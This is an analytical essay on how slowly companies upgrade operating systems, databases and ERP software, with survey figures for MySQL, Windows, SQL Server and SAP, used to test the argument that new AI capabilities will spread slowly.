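# Enterprise software upgrade lag as a precedent for the spread of AI capabilities

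## What upgrade lag is and why it is used to predict AI adoption

Companies often keep using an operating system or a database for years after its maker has released a better version. Facebook, for example, runs some of its most important workloads on MySQL, an open-source database that Oracle develops. *Migrating Facebook to MySQL 8.0* (Facebook, 2021) reports that in July 2021 the company was still moving its servers from version 5.6 to version 8.0, having skipped version 5.7.

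When MySQL 5.7 came out, Facebook's engineers were building a new storage engine, the part of a database that reads and writes stored data, on top of version 5.6. They stayed on 5.6 because upgrading at the same time would have slowed that project. Oracle announced 8.0 as they were finishing the rollout of the new engine to Facebook's main user database. *Lessons Learned from Our Main Database Migrations at Facebook* (Matsunobu, 2018) dates that rollout to August 2017. Nearly four years later, many groups of servers ran entirely on 8.0, and most of the others were still partway through the upgrade.

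Facebook's engineers wanted to move from MySQL 5.6 to 8.0 because the new version had features they needed and 5.6 was nearing the end of its supported life. But Facebook had made more than 1,700 changes of its own to the 5.6 code, and colleagues kept adding more during the move. The team examined over 2,300 changes and carried 1,500 across, which took a couple of years. The upgrade also broke programs that depended on the database. Version 8.0 reserved some new words for its own commands, including "groups" and "rank", so queries failed in applications that had used those words as column names. Monitoring tools broke because the wording of an error log had changed slightly. Facebook wrote that skipping 5.7 made all this harder, because that version could have issued warnings about features that 8.0 was going to drop.

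Few companies maintain their own modified copy of a database, so the porting work is not typical, but the length of the upgrade is less unusual. GitHub (2023) and Uber (Udupi, Singh and Ganesan, 2024) each needed more than a year to move from MySQL 5.7 to 8.0. *Upgrading Uber's MySQL Fleet to version 8.0* describes Uber's process as largely automated.

People who forecast the spread of AI sometimes argue from cases like these that if a well-staffed technology company takes years to upgrade a database, ordinary companies will surely take years to start using a new AI capability.

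### The basic terms

Upgrade lag is the time between the release of a new version and its use by a given company, or by a given share of companies. Its length depends heavily on the chosen endpoint. Some of Facebook's applications moved to MySQL 8.0 early because their owners wanted its new features, so the lag to first use was much shorter than the lag until the last old server was retired.

The installed base is all the copies of a product in use at one time, whatever their version. The share of copies running an old version can differ greatly from the share of companies that still use it. Fortune (2017) reported a survey in which 52% of businesses still had at least one PC running Windows XP, three years after Microsoft had stopped supporting it. Yet XP ran on only 14% of business PCs. Most of those businesses had presumably replaced all but a few of their machines.

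End of support is the date after which the vendor no longer supplies ordinary fixes for a version. Microsoft (2020) typically gives products on a fixed schedule about five years of full support, followed in many cases by a further phase of security updates. Customers who are still not ready can pay for up to three more years of security updates. The software still works after support ends, but newly discovered security holes stay open, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2019), a cyber-security agency, warns that attackers may then target such machines more often. When Microsoft retires an online service, however, customers can no longer use it and have no old copy to fall back on.

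That difference matters for AI because many companies use hosted models, which run on the provider's or a cloud company's servers and which customers access over the network.

An AI agent is a system in which a model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a company database. A learning agent is one that keeps improving from its own work after a company deploys it.

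### Patches, new versions and new technologies

Writers on upgrade lag often group together changes that make very different demands on a company. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), from the US standards agency NIST, treats patches, updates and upgrades as parts of one process, since any of them may close a security hole. That is reasonable for security specialists, but a forecaster needs to distinguish them.

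A security patch fixes a flaw without changing anyone's job, and it is meant to leave the rest of the product unchanged. The company has to decide when to install it and how much to test it first, and its main fear is that the patch will break something.

A new version of a product already in use is a bigger change, because the product now behaves differently. When Facebook upgraded its database, the database's purpose and most of the skills needed to run it stayed the same. The work went into keeping the surrounding programs running.

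Adopting a new technology is different, because the company must first find out what the technology is good for and then rearrange work around it. Everett Rogers's classic theory divides adoption into the stages of knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), which summarises the theory, adds that most failures come in the last two stages, after the company has decided to adopt the technology. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies that use OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, similarly distinguishes having access to a model from building it into everyday work. The usual word for the whole process is diffusion, which means the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes in work needed to use it.

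A new model version is most like an upgrade to a product already in use. Suppose a company uses a hosted model to sort incoming complaints. The new version does the same job over the same connection, but it may phrase its answers differently or follow an instruction more literally, so the company has to check that its written instructions still work and that its other programs can still read the output. For a company that has never used a model, the latest version is a new technology rather than an upgrade.

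An agent's newly acquired ability to learn is harder to classify as either a new version or a new technology. It would probably arrive as a new version, perhaps as a setting that an administrator switches on. But the company would then have to decide which work the agent may learn from, who corrects it, and how to test a system that may behave differently next month. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that every update to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, brings a new round of evaluation and safety checks. The work this creates for the customer resembles the work of adopting a new technology, and that seems to matter more for forecasting than how the ability arrives, at least until agents can do much of the work themselves.

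Learning on the job matters because most current agents do little of it in the full sense. Their weights stay fixed after release, which *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes to the cost and complexity of continual updates. They retain experience mainly as written notes, and S&P Global explains that much of what looks like learning is extra material in the prompt. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that notes can ever replace practice. He imagines a provider updating its base model daily from millions of work sessions, in which case a single change could alter many deployed copies at once.

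Notes can help an agent more than that contrast suggests. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes the memory system they tested, had an agent attempt simulated banking tasks four times each and write itself rules from the corrections it received. Its success rate rose to 2.6 times that of an agent without such a memory. Repeating the same tasks inflates the result, but many agents can share the memory.

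### The inference, step by step

Several writers have argued that companies will be slow to adopt even very capable AI. Friedman, a commentator on business and technology, holds that companies are really adopting a change of process, which is expensive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the debate from the American research organisation RAND, describes the position more fully. Language models drafted most of the survey under the direction of RAND researchers. On the "slow diffusion" view it describes, regulatory approval, liability, organisational change and missing infrastructure will delay adoption however capable the systems become.

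Those arguments draw on many kinds of evidence. The version that rests on enterprise software is narrower:

1. Companies have been slow to upgrade their operating systems and databases.
2. Identifiable causes made them slow, chiefly testing, compliance, the need for formal approval of changes, cost, and support deadlines that lay years away.
3. The same causes apply to AI.
4. Therefore a new AI capability will reach companies slowly.

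The first premise is a matter of measurement, and the second also has good support. Souppaya and Scarfone write that an organisation may be unable to install a change at once because it must wait for a scheduled outage, test the change, update other software that interacts with the product, train staff, or wait for an official body to validate a component. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a claim about causes. A survey of old Windows machines, however large, cannot establish it, because those causes may be absent when the product is an AI model on someone else's servers.

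Facebook's migration took years, and evidence about upgrades like it can support a forecast that AI will take years to spread. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expects the economic effects of AI to take decades, based on the history of technologies such as electricity. Evidence about upgrades gives little help with that forecast, which depends on how long people take to reorganise work. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay by Second Thoughts, adds that before ChatGPT most people would have thought "decades" a fast timetable.

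Some people go further and conclude that slow adoption will give society time to notice dangers and correct them. This is plausible, because if a faulty agent reaches a hundred companies before it reaches a hundred thousand, the early users may discover the fault. But the conclusion assumes that the danger comes from widespread use in ordinary companies, which none of the three premises states. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that risks arise mainly from deployment. Others, as Sarma and colleagues report, worry that AI could speed up AI research inside the laboratories well before most of the economy had changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that policies designed for rapid deployment may come too early, while policies that assume slow adoption may fail to manage the risks.

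### Where the inference can fail

The most obvious weakness in the comparison is that customers don't always control when their software is updated. Facebook could stay on version 5.6 because it ran its own servers and nobody could take the software away. Souppaya and Scarfone distinguish between changes that an organisation distributes itself and changes that the vendor delivers, for example from the cloud. They note that a company which rents software as an online service leaves the patching to the vendor. Where AI arrives through updates whose timing the vendor sets, a customer's habit of waiting may delay adoption much less.

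The work an upgrade requires may differ as well. A company that reaches a model over the network does not have 1,700 private modifications to carry across, but it may have connected the model to many other systems. Evans estimates in *AI, tools and transformation* that a typical big American company has hundreds and perhaps thousands of pieces of software, and often does not know exactly how many. People who expect rapid diffusion reply that sufficiently capable AI systems, unlike databases, would handle much of their own installation and learn the rest on the job.

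How fast the product improves also matters. Facebook skipped MySQL 5.7 and got its features later, along with those of 8.0. The delay had drawbacks, but Facebook could evidently tolerate them. If each new AI model is far better than the last, a company that skips one gives up more, and its competitors may gain more by moving first. But the company might equally decide that a new model isn't worth the trouble because the next one will arrive soon.

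The average company may also be the wrong one to watch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, clinical integration and the training of doctors. *How Organizations Use AI* suggests that larger firms, and those that have already invested heavily in intangible assets, may be better placed to find good uses for AI. An average across all these cases is a sensible guide to national productivity, but a poor guide to a danger that a few early users, or the AI developers themselves, could cause alone.

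## How long companies take to replace operating systems and databases

In spring 2026, the typical server in a long-running survey of SQL Server, Microsoft's database, ran a version about six and a half years old. The next version had been out for about three and a half years. A forecaster who measures the upgrade delay from the release of the installed version will therefore predict a delay nearly twice as long as one who measures it from the release of the next version.

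### Three measures of the lag

The time a new version takes to reach 10% of the installed base shows how soon the more eager customers upgrade, and it is often known within two years of a release. But that 10% could belong to a few firms that upgraded every machine, or to many that each upgraded a test server. Reaching 10% quickly also doesn't guarantee that the other 90% will follow.

The median version age is the number of years since the vendor released the version on the middle copy, when all copies in use are ranked from newest version to oldest. It describes a typical machine, but the versions on the oldest tenth could be five years old or twenty without changing the median. It also depends on how often the vendor releases new versions. If a vendor releases one every six years, a customer who always upgrades on the first day will still run software that is, on average, three years old.

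The share left at end of support is the percentage of copies still on a version when its support ends. The vendor chooses that date, and a later date produces a smaller share even if customers upgrade at the same speed. The percentage does not distinguish machines whose owners have bought extra patches from machines that everyone has forgotten. It also leaves out changes just after the deadline, which were large for Windows 10.

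### Windows

Microsoft released Windows 11 in October 2021 as a free update for Windows 10 users. TechRadar's *Barely anyone has upgraded to Windows 11, survey claims* reports that about a month later it ran on 0.21% of more than ten million devices scanned by Lansweeper, whose software keeps inventories of companies' equipment. Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting more than seven years earlier, ran on 3.62%.

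Many PCs could not upgrade to Windows 11 because it requires a fairly recent processor and a security chip. Based on 30 million PCs in 60,000 organisations, Lansweeper estimated that only 44.5% of business machines qualified for the automatic upgrade (reported by Hellard in *Windows 11 has fewer users than both Windows 7 and Windows XP*).

More than three years after Windows 11 was released, Lansweeper's *Windows 11 adoption rising* (2025) found it on only 30.48% of machines, while Windows 10 ran on 59.79%. Windows 11 overtook Windows 10 in business use by September 2025, according to Dochy's *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (2025), which used a sample of over eight million devices. Support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October. Libeer's *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (2026) puts its share of machines at that point in the low to mid-40s, in percent. CrowdStrike's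 *Windows 10 End of Support* cites a similar figure for enterprises, 39.9%. By July 2026, Lansweeper reported Windows 10 at 16.9% and Windows 11 at 78.8%.

Windows 11 took more than three years to gain its first 30 percentage points, but only about a year and a half to gain the next 48. Between mid-2025 and July 2026, about a third of all the Windows machines in Lansweeper's data left Windows 10.

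However, companies had already spent years replacing old PCs with new ones that came with Windows 11, and a firm with suitable hardware and tested applications can finish upgrading quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 continues gaining traction, nears 75% market share* suggests that many users got the new system by buying a computer rather than by deciding to upgrade. Lansweeper's samples also differ from one date to the next. Even so, companies evidently don't adopt new software at a fixed pace, since many waited until the deadline gave them a reason to upgrade.

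Libeer writes that migration has since "slowed to a crawl", though her figures show Windows 10 losing 1.7 points between June and July 2026, a little over half the average monthly loss since the deadline.

Smaller businesses were furthest behind in July 2026, with Windows 10 on 21.4% of their Windows machines, compared with 16.6% in enterprises. Computer Weekly's *A fifth of PC devices still on Windows 10* (2026) put the figure for all devices at almost 22%, but Lansweeper itself published 16.9%. If the sample consists only of enterprises and smaller businesses, Lansweeper's overall figure implies that only about one device in sixteen belongs to a smaller business. The 16.9% figure would then mainly reflect large organisations that keep track of their equipment, and the share across all companies would probably be higher.

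Before the deadline, the largest organisations appeared to be behind. ControlUp, which sells device-management software, analysed more than a million devices and found that organisations with more than 10,000 Windows machines had moved only 42% of them off Windows 10, according to the trade site APMdigest. But Libeer cites a finding by the research firm Omdia that roughly two-thirds of enterprises had finished by the deadline. Both could be true if the unfinished third included many of the largest organisations. In that case, those organisations must have moved quickly afterwards, since only a sixth of enterprise machines were still on Windows 10 nine months after the deadline.

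The industry figures for July 2026 range widely:

| Industry | Windows machines still on Windows 10 |
|---|---|
| Healthcare and pharmaceuticals | 23.0% |
| Consumer and retail | 22.7% |
| Manufacturing | 18.0% |
| Technology, telecoms and logistics | about 11–12% |

Unsuitable hardware no longer explains much of this delay. Only 2.8% of the remaining Windows 10 devices, and 1.1% of those in healthcare, fail to meet Windows 11's requirements. Hospitals may still have reason to hesitate, because changing the software in a certified medical device can mean certifying it again. Omdia says smaller firms are usually held back by money, and it expects their migration to continue well into 2027.

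### Why web traffic is a weaker guide

The best-known public figures on Windows versions come from StatCounter, a web-analytics company. Windows Central's *Windows 11 market share jumped double-digits two months in a row* (2026) reports that StatCounter's figure for Windows 11 rose from 50.73% in December 2025 to 62.41% in January 2026 and 72.78% in February. Microsoft counts 1.6 billion active Windows PCs, according to Windows Latest (2026), so a rise of 22 points would mean that roughly 350 million PCs changed version in two months. In Lansweeper's data, Windows 10 took about eight months to lose a similar share.

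Windows Central's *Windows 11 has seemingly burst through the wall* explains that StatCounter tracks page views on more than 1.5 million websites and has no access to Microsoft's figures. An office computer used for browsing all day therefore counts for more than a shop till that never opens a web page, and home computers count alongside business ones. A change in who visits those websites can look like a change in what people have installed. In November 2024, for instance, StatCounter showed Windows 11 falling from 35.6% to 34.9% while Windows 10 gained, according to heise online's *Windows 10*, though it seems unlikely that many people were switching back.

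StatCounter's level for February 2026 is at least compatible with Lansweeper's for July. The monthly movements are the part to distrust.

Manufacturers' figures may include household computers as well as business ones. HP, which sells to both markets, told investors in May 2026 that roughly 30% of its installed base still ran Windows 10, when Lansweeper's figure was below 20%. Household computers may account for some of the gap.

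### Earlier Windows migrations

Windows 7 came out in 2009, eight years after XP, and Windows 10 followed in 2015. The figures for these migrations mostly count the machines still running the old version. XP lost support in April 2014, and three years later Fortune reported a survey that found it on 14% of business PCs. Windows 10 fell to about that level within nine months of losing support. The XP figure comes from a survey of businesses and the Windows 10 figure from a scan of devices, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the recent migration was faster.

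Windows 7 also stayed in use after its support ended in January 2020. Businesses running it later outnumbered those running Windows 11 by a considerable margin, according to BetaNews' *Considerably more businesses running Windows 7 than Windows 11*. The comparison somewhat exaggerates Windows 7's staying power, since Windows 11 was new and many PCs could not run it.

Software can also be newer than its version name suggests. In early 2025, the median business PC in Lansweeper's data ran Windows 10, which was then nearly ten years old. But Microsoft had repeatedly updated Windows 10 without renaming it, most recently in 2022, so the software on an up-to-date PC was much newer.

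### SQL Server

The consultant Brent Ozar ran a monitoring service for SQL Server and reported each quarter which versions his customers used. The latest figures, for spring 2026, come from his *SQL ConstantCare® Population Report* (2026). That edition is probably the last, since he began closing the service in June (*We’re Discontinuing SQL ConstantCare and the Consultant Toolkit. Here’s Why*, 2026). The earlier columns below come from his summer 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports.

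| Version | Released | Summer 2023 | Summer 2024 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | late 2025 | – | – | one server | 1% |
| 2022 | late 2022 | 1% | 10% | 24% | 31% |
| 2019 | late 2019 | 38% | 48% | 45% | 42% |
| 2017 | late 2017 | 19% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| 2016 | mid-2016 | 27% | 19% | 12% | 9% |
| 2014 and older | – | 13% | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| Azure (hosted by Microsoft) | – | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

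Ozar writes that the 2019 version took a year to pass 10% and the 2022 version took a year and a half. In his quarterly figures, the 2022 version took slightly longer. It had 7% in spring 2024, about eighteen months after release, and reached 10% that summer.

The slower start may have been due more to the product than to the customers. In his autumn 2025 report, Ozar recalls that the 2022 version came too late for companies that had to move off the 2008 and 2012 versions. It also lacked some of its features for a year, and its early updates caused problems. He expected the 2025 version to spread faster. Its share was 1% about half a year after release, in line with the early months of its two predecessors, so it is too early to judge his forecast.

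The median server in the spring 2026 figures runs SQL Server 2019, which Microsoft released about six and a half years earlier, in November 2019. More current servers make up 34% of the total: 2% in Microsoft's hosted service, 1% on the 2025 version and 31% on the 2022 version. The 2019 version accounts for the next 42%, which brings the total to 76%.

Until November 2022, however, there was no newer version to install. A company running SQL Server 2019 was fully up to date for those three years, and only then did it begin to fall behind:

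6.5 years of age = 3 years as the latest version + 3.5 years behind

The three years reflect Microsoft's release schedule, so a forecaster estimating how customers would treat a product with more frequent releases should leave them out. The three and a half years better measure customers' delay, but the measure is incomplete because the median server has not upgraded yet.

The median also moves in jumps. When versions from 2022 or later make up more than half of servers, the median version will become three years newer from one quarter to the next, even if only a few percent of servers have changed.

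One way to measure how long an upgrade took is to track the share of servers running a given version or a newer one. In summer 2023, 39% of the servers in Ozar's sample ran SQL Server 2019 or later. By spring 2024 the share was 56%, according to his report for that quarter. So the improvements in the 2019 version took a little over four years to reach half the sample. The 2022 version seems to be spreading somewhat more slowly. About three and a half years after its release, 32% of servers ran it or its successor.

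Ozar's sample is small, at 3,124 servers in summer 2023, and self-selected. It covers organisations that know his work and want monitoring, as Curated SQL's *The SQL ConstantCare Population Report* (2022) points out. Voice of the DBA's *The Choice of SQL Server Version* (2023) adds that the service suits companies without skilled database administrators, which might be slower than average to upgrade. Customers also come and go, so changes in the shares may partly reflect changes in who subscribes.

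A much larger count suggests that, on balance, Ozar's sample overrepresents newer versions. Lansweeper scanned more than a million SQL Server installations in 2024, shortly before support for the 2014 version ended. TechRadar's *A shockingly high number of active SQL servers are no longer supported* reports that 19.8% were already unsupported and another 12% ran the 2014 version. That makes 31.8% on the 2014 version or older, compared with 10% in Ozar's report for that spring. Ozar himself suspected such a gap, reasoning that people don't bother to monitor their oldest servers.

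The difference is large enough to change the median. If Lansweeper's 31.8% was right and the remaining servers were spread across the newer versions as Ozar's were, the median version in spring 2024 would have been SQL Server 2017 rather than 2019, making it about two years older.

### Skipped versions

SQL Server 2017 never became the standard choice. Its share peaked at 24% in 2020, about three years after its release, and companies then passed over it for the 2019 version, according to Brent Ozar's winter 2026 report. The only fault he found with the 2017 version was that it came out too soon after the 2016 one. A reader of his 2023 report, who was planning upgrades for about 250 servers, likewise said his company had skipped the 2014 and 2017 versions because they came too close together for its regular upgrade cycle.

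If a vendor releases a version every two and a half years, a company that upgrades every five years will skip half the versions, however good they are. Companies that moved from Windows XP to 7 also skipped Vista, and those that moved from 7 to 10 skipped 8. In Lansweeper's late 2021 scan, Windows 8 ran on 0.95% of devices, about a quarter of XP's share.

When many companies skip a version, its share of servers understates how widely its improvements spread. SQL Server 2017 ran on only 9% of the servers in spring 2026, but 83% ran that version or a newer one. Skipping it mostly delayed its features, as happened when Facebook skipped MySQL 5.7.

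Adoption of SQL Server 2019 didn't really take off until late 2022, when its successor appeared. Ozar suggests that some customers may prefer to stay one version behind. Another possible explanation is that customers had been waiting for the 2022 version but settled for the older one once they saw the new features and prices. Even a new server can start out with software that is several years old. A commenter who works in manufacturing wrote in 2025 that his company had still been installing the 2019 version in 2024 and was now installing the 2022 one. He doubted that he would recommend the 2025 version before 2027.

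It is hard to tell early on whether customers are skipping a version or just waiting. In summer 2023, Brent Ozar wrote that companies were skipping SQL Server 2022, which had fallen from 52 monitored servers to 46. Glenn Berry disagreed in a comment. He blamed the slow start on a late first update and a delay to the management tool released alongside it, and he expected adoption to rise. The version's share later rose from 13% to 21% in a single quarter, according to Ozar's winter 2025 report. At least ten times as many of Ozar's monitored servers ran it in spring 2026 as in summer 2023.

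### MySQL and other open-source databases

*Percona In-Product Telemetry* (Gatz, 2024) found that MySQL 5.7 was still in wide use about ten months after its support ended, and that people were still setting up new copies. The data came from Percona, which distributes its own builds of open-source databases and sells support for them. Its database software reports new installations, and its monitoring tool records which versions are running.

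Users told Gatz that they saw no reason to replace something that worked. He adds that version 5.7 is known for its stability and outperforms the two long-term versions that followed it, 8.0 and 8.4. For a customer who doesn't need the new features, the newer version isn't obviously better, so waiting does less harm than the word "lag" suggests.

Percona's count of new installations may not reflect what companies typically run. Many of the installations run in containers, packaged copies of a program that start and stop as needed. One of Gatz's readers pointed out that a large team of developers could start hundreds on their own machines for every few that serve customers. Gatz acknowledges that the early system could not track how long an installation lasted. Percona also sells fixes for versions that have passed their deadline, so its users may include an unusually large share of late upgraders.

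Support for MySQL 8.0 ended in April 2026, according to MySQL's release notes. Facebook was still moving to that version in July 2021, so any company that took as long had less than five years before the next deadline. Quilty (2025), writing for Percona in *MySQL 8.0 End of Life Date*, warns that leaving 8.0 can take years of planning in a large fleet, though Percona sells help with such upgrades. Customers who rent the database may have less say over when they upgrade, since the provider can set the date, as DigitalOcean does in *MySQL 8.0 End of Life and Forced Upgrades Beginning 30 October 2026*.

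PostgreSQL, another open-source database, showed a different pattern in Percona's data, with users leaving old versions before support ended. In September 2024, use of its two newest versions, 15 and 16, was growing quickly. Version 12 was in decline with two months of support left, and so was version 13 with more than a year left. Percona offers support for expired versions of MySQL but saw no need to do so for PostgreSQL.

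Ease of upgrading can't fully explain such differences. Gatz describes moving between major versions of MongoDB, a third database, as relatively straightforward and low-risk. Version 6.0 accounted for nearly 87% of new installations, but he was surprised that users approached 7.0 cautiously. The lag evidently varies a good deal between products, so no single database can represent enterprise software in general.

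### The long tail

After the main migration, a small group of old machines usually remains and shrinks very slowly. SQL Server 2014 made up 6% of Ozar's sample two months before its support ended in July 2024, and still made up 5% in autumn 2025. SQL Server 2016, by contrast, fell from 27% in summer 2023 to 9% in spring 2026, before the 14 July 2026 deadline announced in Microsoft's *SQL Server 2016 end of support is here* (2026). If it then follows the 2014 version, most of that 9% will still be there in 2027.

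Some of these machines have been forgotten. One of Ozar's readers wrote that a network security scan can turn up a server and database that nobody remembered. Other machines do jobs that their owners would rather not disturb. In 2024 a prospective client asked Ozar for help with SQL Server 2005, and he declined. Old systems are especially common among the computers that control industrial equipment. Libeer cites a 2026 survey of European industrial operators by the security company TXOne, in which six in ten said at least half of these computers ran old versions of Windows.

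Companies can buy further patches for Windows 10, starting at $66 for the first year, but Lansweeper found them on only 14% of Windows 10 devices, according to Slashdot's *Windows 10 Still Being Used, Often Unpatched and Insecure*. Not all the devices without them are exposed, because Microsoft still supports some special editions of Windows 10 on a separate schedule. But if most owners were partway through a careful migration, more of them would probably have bought patches to cover the interval. Many probably have no date for upgrading and will keep the old system until the machine needs replacing.

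## Long-term-support releases, paid extensions and end-of-support deadlines

Many companies that run old software do so by choice. They use a long-term-support release, a version that the vendor promises to fix for years without adding features, and some pay extra to extend that support.

### How a long-term-support channel works

For a long-term-support release, the vendor picks a version, stops changing what it does, and publishes the date when fixes will end. When the vendor's engineers fix a security hole in the current version, they check whether the older version has it too and, if so, adapt the fix to the old code, a practice called backporting. The customer's system becomes safer but otherwise behaves as before. A company on such a release is therefore behind on features but largely up to date on security, and only the delay in features is relevant to a forecast about AI capabilities.

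Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system to companies, publishes fixes for an old release in a separate stream from those for newer releases. It normally copies back fixes only for the security flaws it judges more serious and the bugs it judges more urgent, so a supported system can still have known minor flaws.

MySQL has long-term-support releases and "Innovation" releases. Within a long-term series, its developers add and remove features only in the first release. Innovation releases bring new features sooner, but they may drop old functions, change how queries run, or reserve new words. New reserved words in version 8.0 broke some of Facebook's queries. MySQL's developers consider both kinds of release fit for production and recommend Innovation releases to teams with many automated tests. Those teams have to keep upgrading, because support for each Innovation release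 ends when the next one appears.

Updates within a MySQL long-term series are also easier to undo. The data format stays the same throughout the series, so a customer can return to the previous version if something breaks. Going back from an Innovation release means exporting all the data and loading it again. But customers can't save work by putting off upgrades, because MySQL doesn't support skipping a long-term series. A company that is two series behind has to upgrade twice.

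### How long vendors support old versions

The periods below come from Canonical's *Ubuntu release cycle* and the equivalent pages from MySQL, Red Hat, Oracle and Microsoft. Canonical makes Ubuntu, another version of Linux. Oracle maintains Java, a programming platform that many business applications run on.

| Product | Fast channel | Long-term release, ordinary support | Longest support with extensions |
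|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL | until the next release | 5 years | 8 years |
| Ubuntu | 9 months | 5 years | 15 years |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux | – | 10 years | 14 years, then renewable each year |
| Java | 6 months | 5 years | usually 8 years, nearly 17 for Java 8 |
| Windows Enterprise | 3 years | 5 years for the 2024 release (10 in the edition for specialised equipment) | 13 years for the 2016 release |

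These policies allow a lot of lag even when companies meet every deadline. Canonical releases a long-term-support version of Ubuntu every two years. Suppose a company stays on each version until free support ends and then moves to the newest. It will leave the April 2022 version in May 2027 for the April 2026 one, which it will keep until May 2031. Its version of Ubuntu will be between one and five years old, averaging about three. If the company pays for the full 15 years of support each time, the average rises to about eight.

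Canonical's *Ubuntu releases* estimates that 95% of Ubuntu installations are long-term-support versions, although some of those users may simply have installed the version that Canonical recommends. Microsoft, by contrast, says its long-term channel for Windows is meant for special-purpose devices, which typically do a single important task, and not for most of an organisation's PCs. That channel therefore can't explain why so many ordinary office computers stayed on Windows 10.

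Customers with the strongest reasons to keep an old release will pay for longer support. When Canonical (2025) extended its maximum coverage to 15 years, it cited heavily regulated industries and those tied to particular hardware, where an upgrade can disrupt security and compliance arrangements. Such a company may be paying because it can't easily upgrade, rather than because it prefers the old version.

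Staying on an old version of Java can cost a company more than upgrading. Oracle planned to start charging businesses for new updates to Java 21 after September 2026. They can avoid that charge by moving to Java 25, the next long-term version, which was released in September 2025 and is free for business use.

Oracle's deadlines also give some customers little reason to upgrade quickly. Oracle has promised paying customers support for Java 11, released in 2018, until January 2032. Support for Java 21, released in 2023, currently ends in September 2031, though Oracle says it may extend that date. On the published dates, a customer that upgraded from Java 11 to Java 21 would lose support about four months sooner than if it had stayed on Java 11.

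### The price of keeping Windows 10

Businesses that were not ready to leave Windows 10 when support ended in October 2025 could buy Extended Security Updates. Leznek (2024), in *When to use Windows 10 Extended Security Updates*, gives Microsoft's list price as $61 per device for the first year, doubling each year for a maximum of three years. For a fleet of 1,000 machines, the bill is:

| Year | Price per machine | Cost for 1,000 machines |
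|---|---|---|
| 1 | $61 | $61,000 |
| 2 | $122 | $122,000 |
| 3 | $244 | $244,000 |
| Total | $427 | $427,000 |

Computer Weekly and some other outlets reported a first-year price of $66, which would raise the total to $462,000, but Microsoft's figure is still $61. In February 2026 Microsoft set the same starting price for the 2016 long-term edition of Windows 10, which had already had ten years of support.

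The price per machine doubles each year, so a company has to halve its number of old machines annually to keep its bill level. If it covers 1,000 machines in the first year, 500 in the second and 250 in the third, it pays $61,000 each year, or $183,000 in total. Joining late saves nothing on the machines that remain, because Microsoft also charges for the years missed. A company that first enrols a PC in the second year, which began in November 2026, pays $183 for the two years.

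Microsoft also uses the price to steer customers towards its other services. Companies that manage their updates through its cloud tools pay $45 per machine in the first year. If that price also doubles each year, the three-year total for 1,000 machines is $315,000. Microsoft says Windows 10 machines that run on its own cloud get the updates at no extra charge.

The paid updates provide security fixes but no new features, and technical support covers only problems with the updates themselves. Computer Weekly reports that business buyers are moving towards PCs costing $800 or more. One year of patches is cheap compared with that, but three years cost more than half as much as an $800 PC. Most of the remaining Windows 10 machines could run Windows 11, so for them the alternative to paying for patches is the labour and testing of an upgrade rather than a new computer. Many large companies could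 afford to wait at an average of about $142 per machine per year, but most of the remaining Windows 10 devices don't have the updates.

### What deadlines do

Windows 10 migrations were concentrated both before and after the deadline. The system's share of the machines in Lansweeper's scans fell by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points in 2025 before support ended, and by about 25 points in the nine months afterwards. Ordinary PC replacement probably accounts for some of both falls, but many companies evidently did not treat the date as a firm deadline. Deadlines do much less to remove the last few installations, as the lingering use of SQL Server 2014 showed.

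### SAP's extended deadline

Companies with larger systems can miss even a deadline that is many years away. The German company SAP makes software that large businesses use to manage their accounts, orders and stock. In 2015 it released S/4HANA to replace ECC, an older system in its Business Suite 7 set of products.

SAP originally committed to maintaining Business Suite 7 until the end of 2025, according to ASUG's *SAP Extends Maintenance for SAP Business Suite 7*. In February 2020 SAP moved the end of ordinary maintenance to 2027 and offered extended maintenance until the end of 2030. The extension adds two percentage points to SAP's maintenance rate, or $200,000 a year for a customer whose fee is a percentage of a $10 million contract value. Unlike the price of Windows 10 updates, this premium doesn't rise each year, so it gives customers less reason to upgrade quickly.

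In 2025 SAP added another option covering 2031 to 2033, acknowledging that its largest and most complex customers might not finish by 2030. To qualify, customers must move their old systems to SAP's private cloud service by the end of 2030. Those who signed up for that service by the end of 2025 will pay no premium when the option begins, while those who signed up in 2026 will pay 20% more.

Adoption of S/4HANA was slow for most of this period. Gartner's *SAP S/4HANA adoption reaches 39% of ECC customers by Q4 2024* (2025) counts customers who had bought a licence, only an early step towards using the system. Most ECC customers had not bought one by then, almost ten years after the release and three years before ordinary maintenance was due to end.

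German-speaking customers have moved further since then. DSAG (2026), their user association, surveyed 198 companies in December 2025 and January 2026 and found that 54% still used ECC or the older suite, down from 68% in 2024. S/4HANA was in use at 56% of companies on their own servers. These groups overlap because many companies run the old and new systems side by side. Among those still planning to invest in ECC, 37% intended to switch by the end of 2027 and almost half by the end of 2030.

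SAP customers appear to be rushing to switch as 2027 approaches. *ERP Migration and Transformation 2026* (Holland, 2026) reports a sponsored survey of 296 SAPinsider community members, most of them in the United States. About a third said they had completed the move. Another 35% planned to switch by the end of 2026, more than twice the share that had planned to do so a year earlier. Holland doubts that many of them will manage it unless they had already started, so the apparent rush partly reflects hopeful planning. He also writes that SAP stopped publishing adoption figures several years ago because growth in adoption was roughly steady, and that this growth has only recently sped up.

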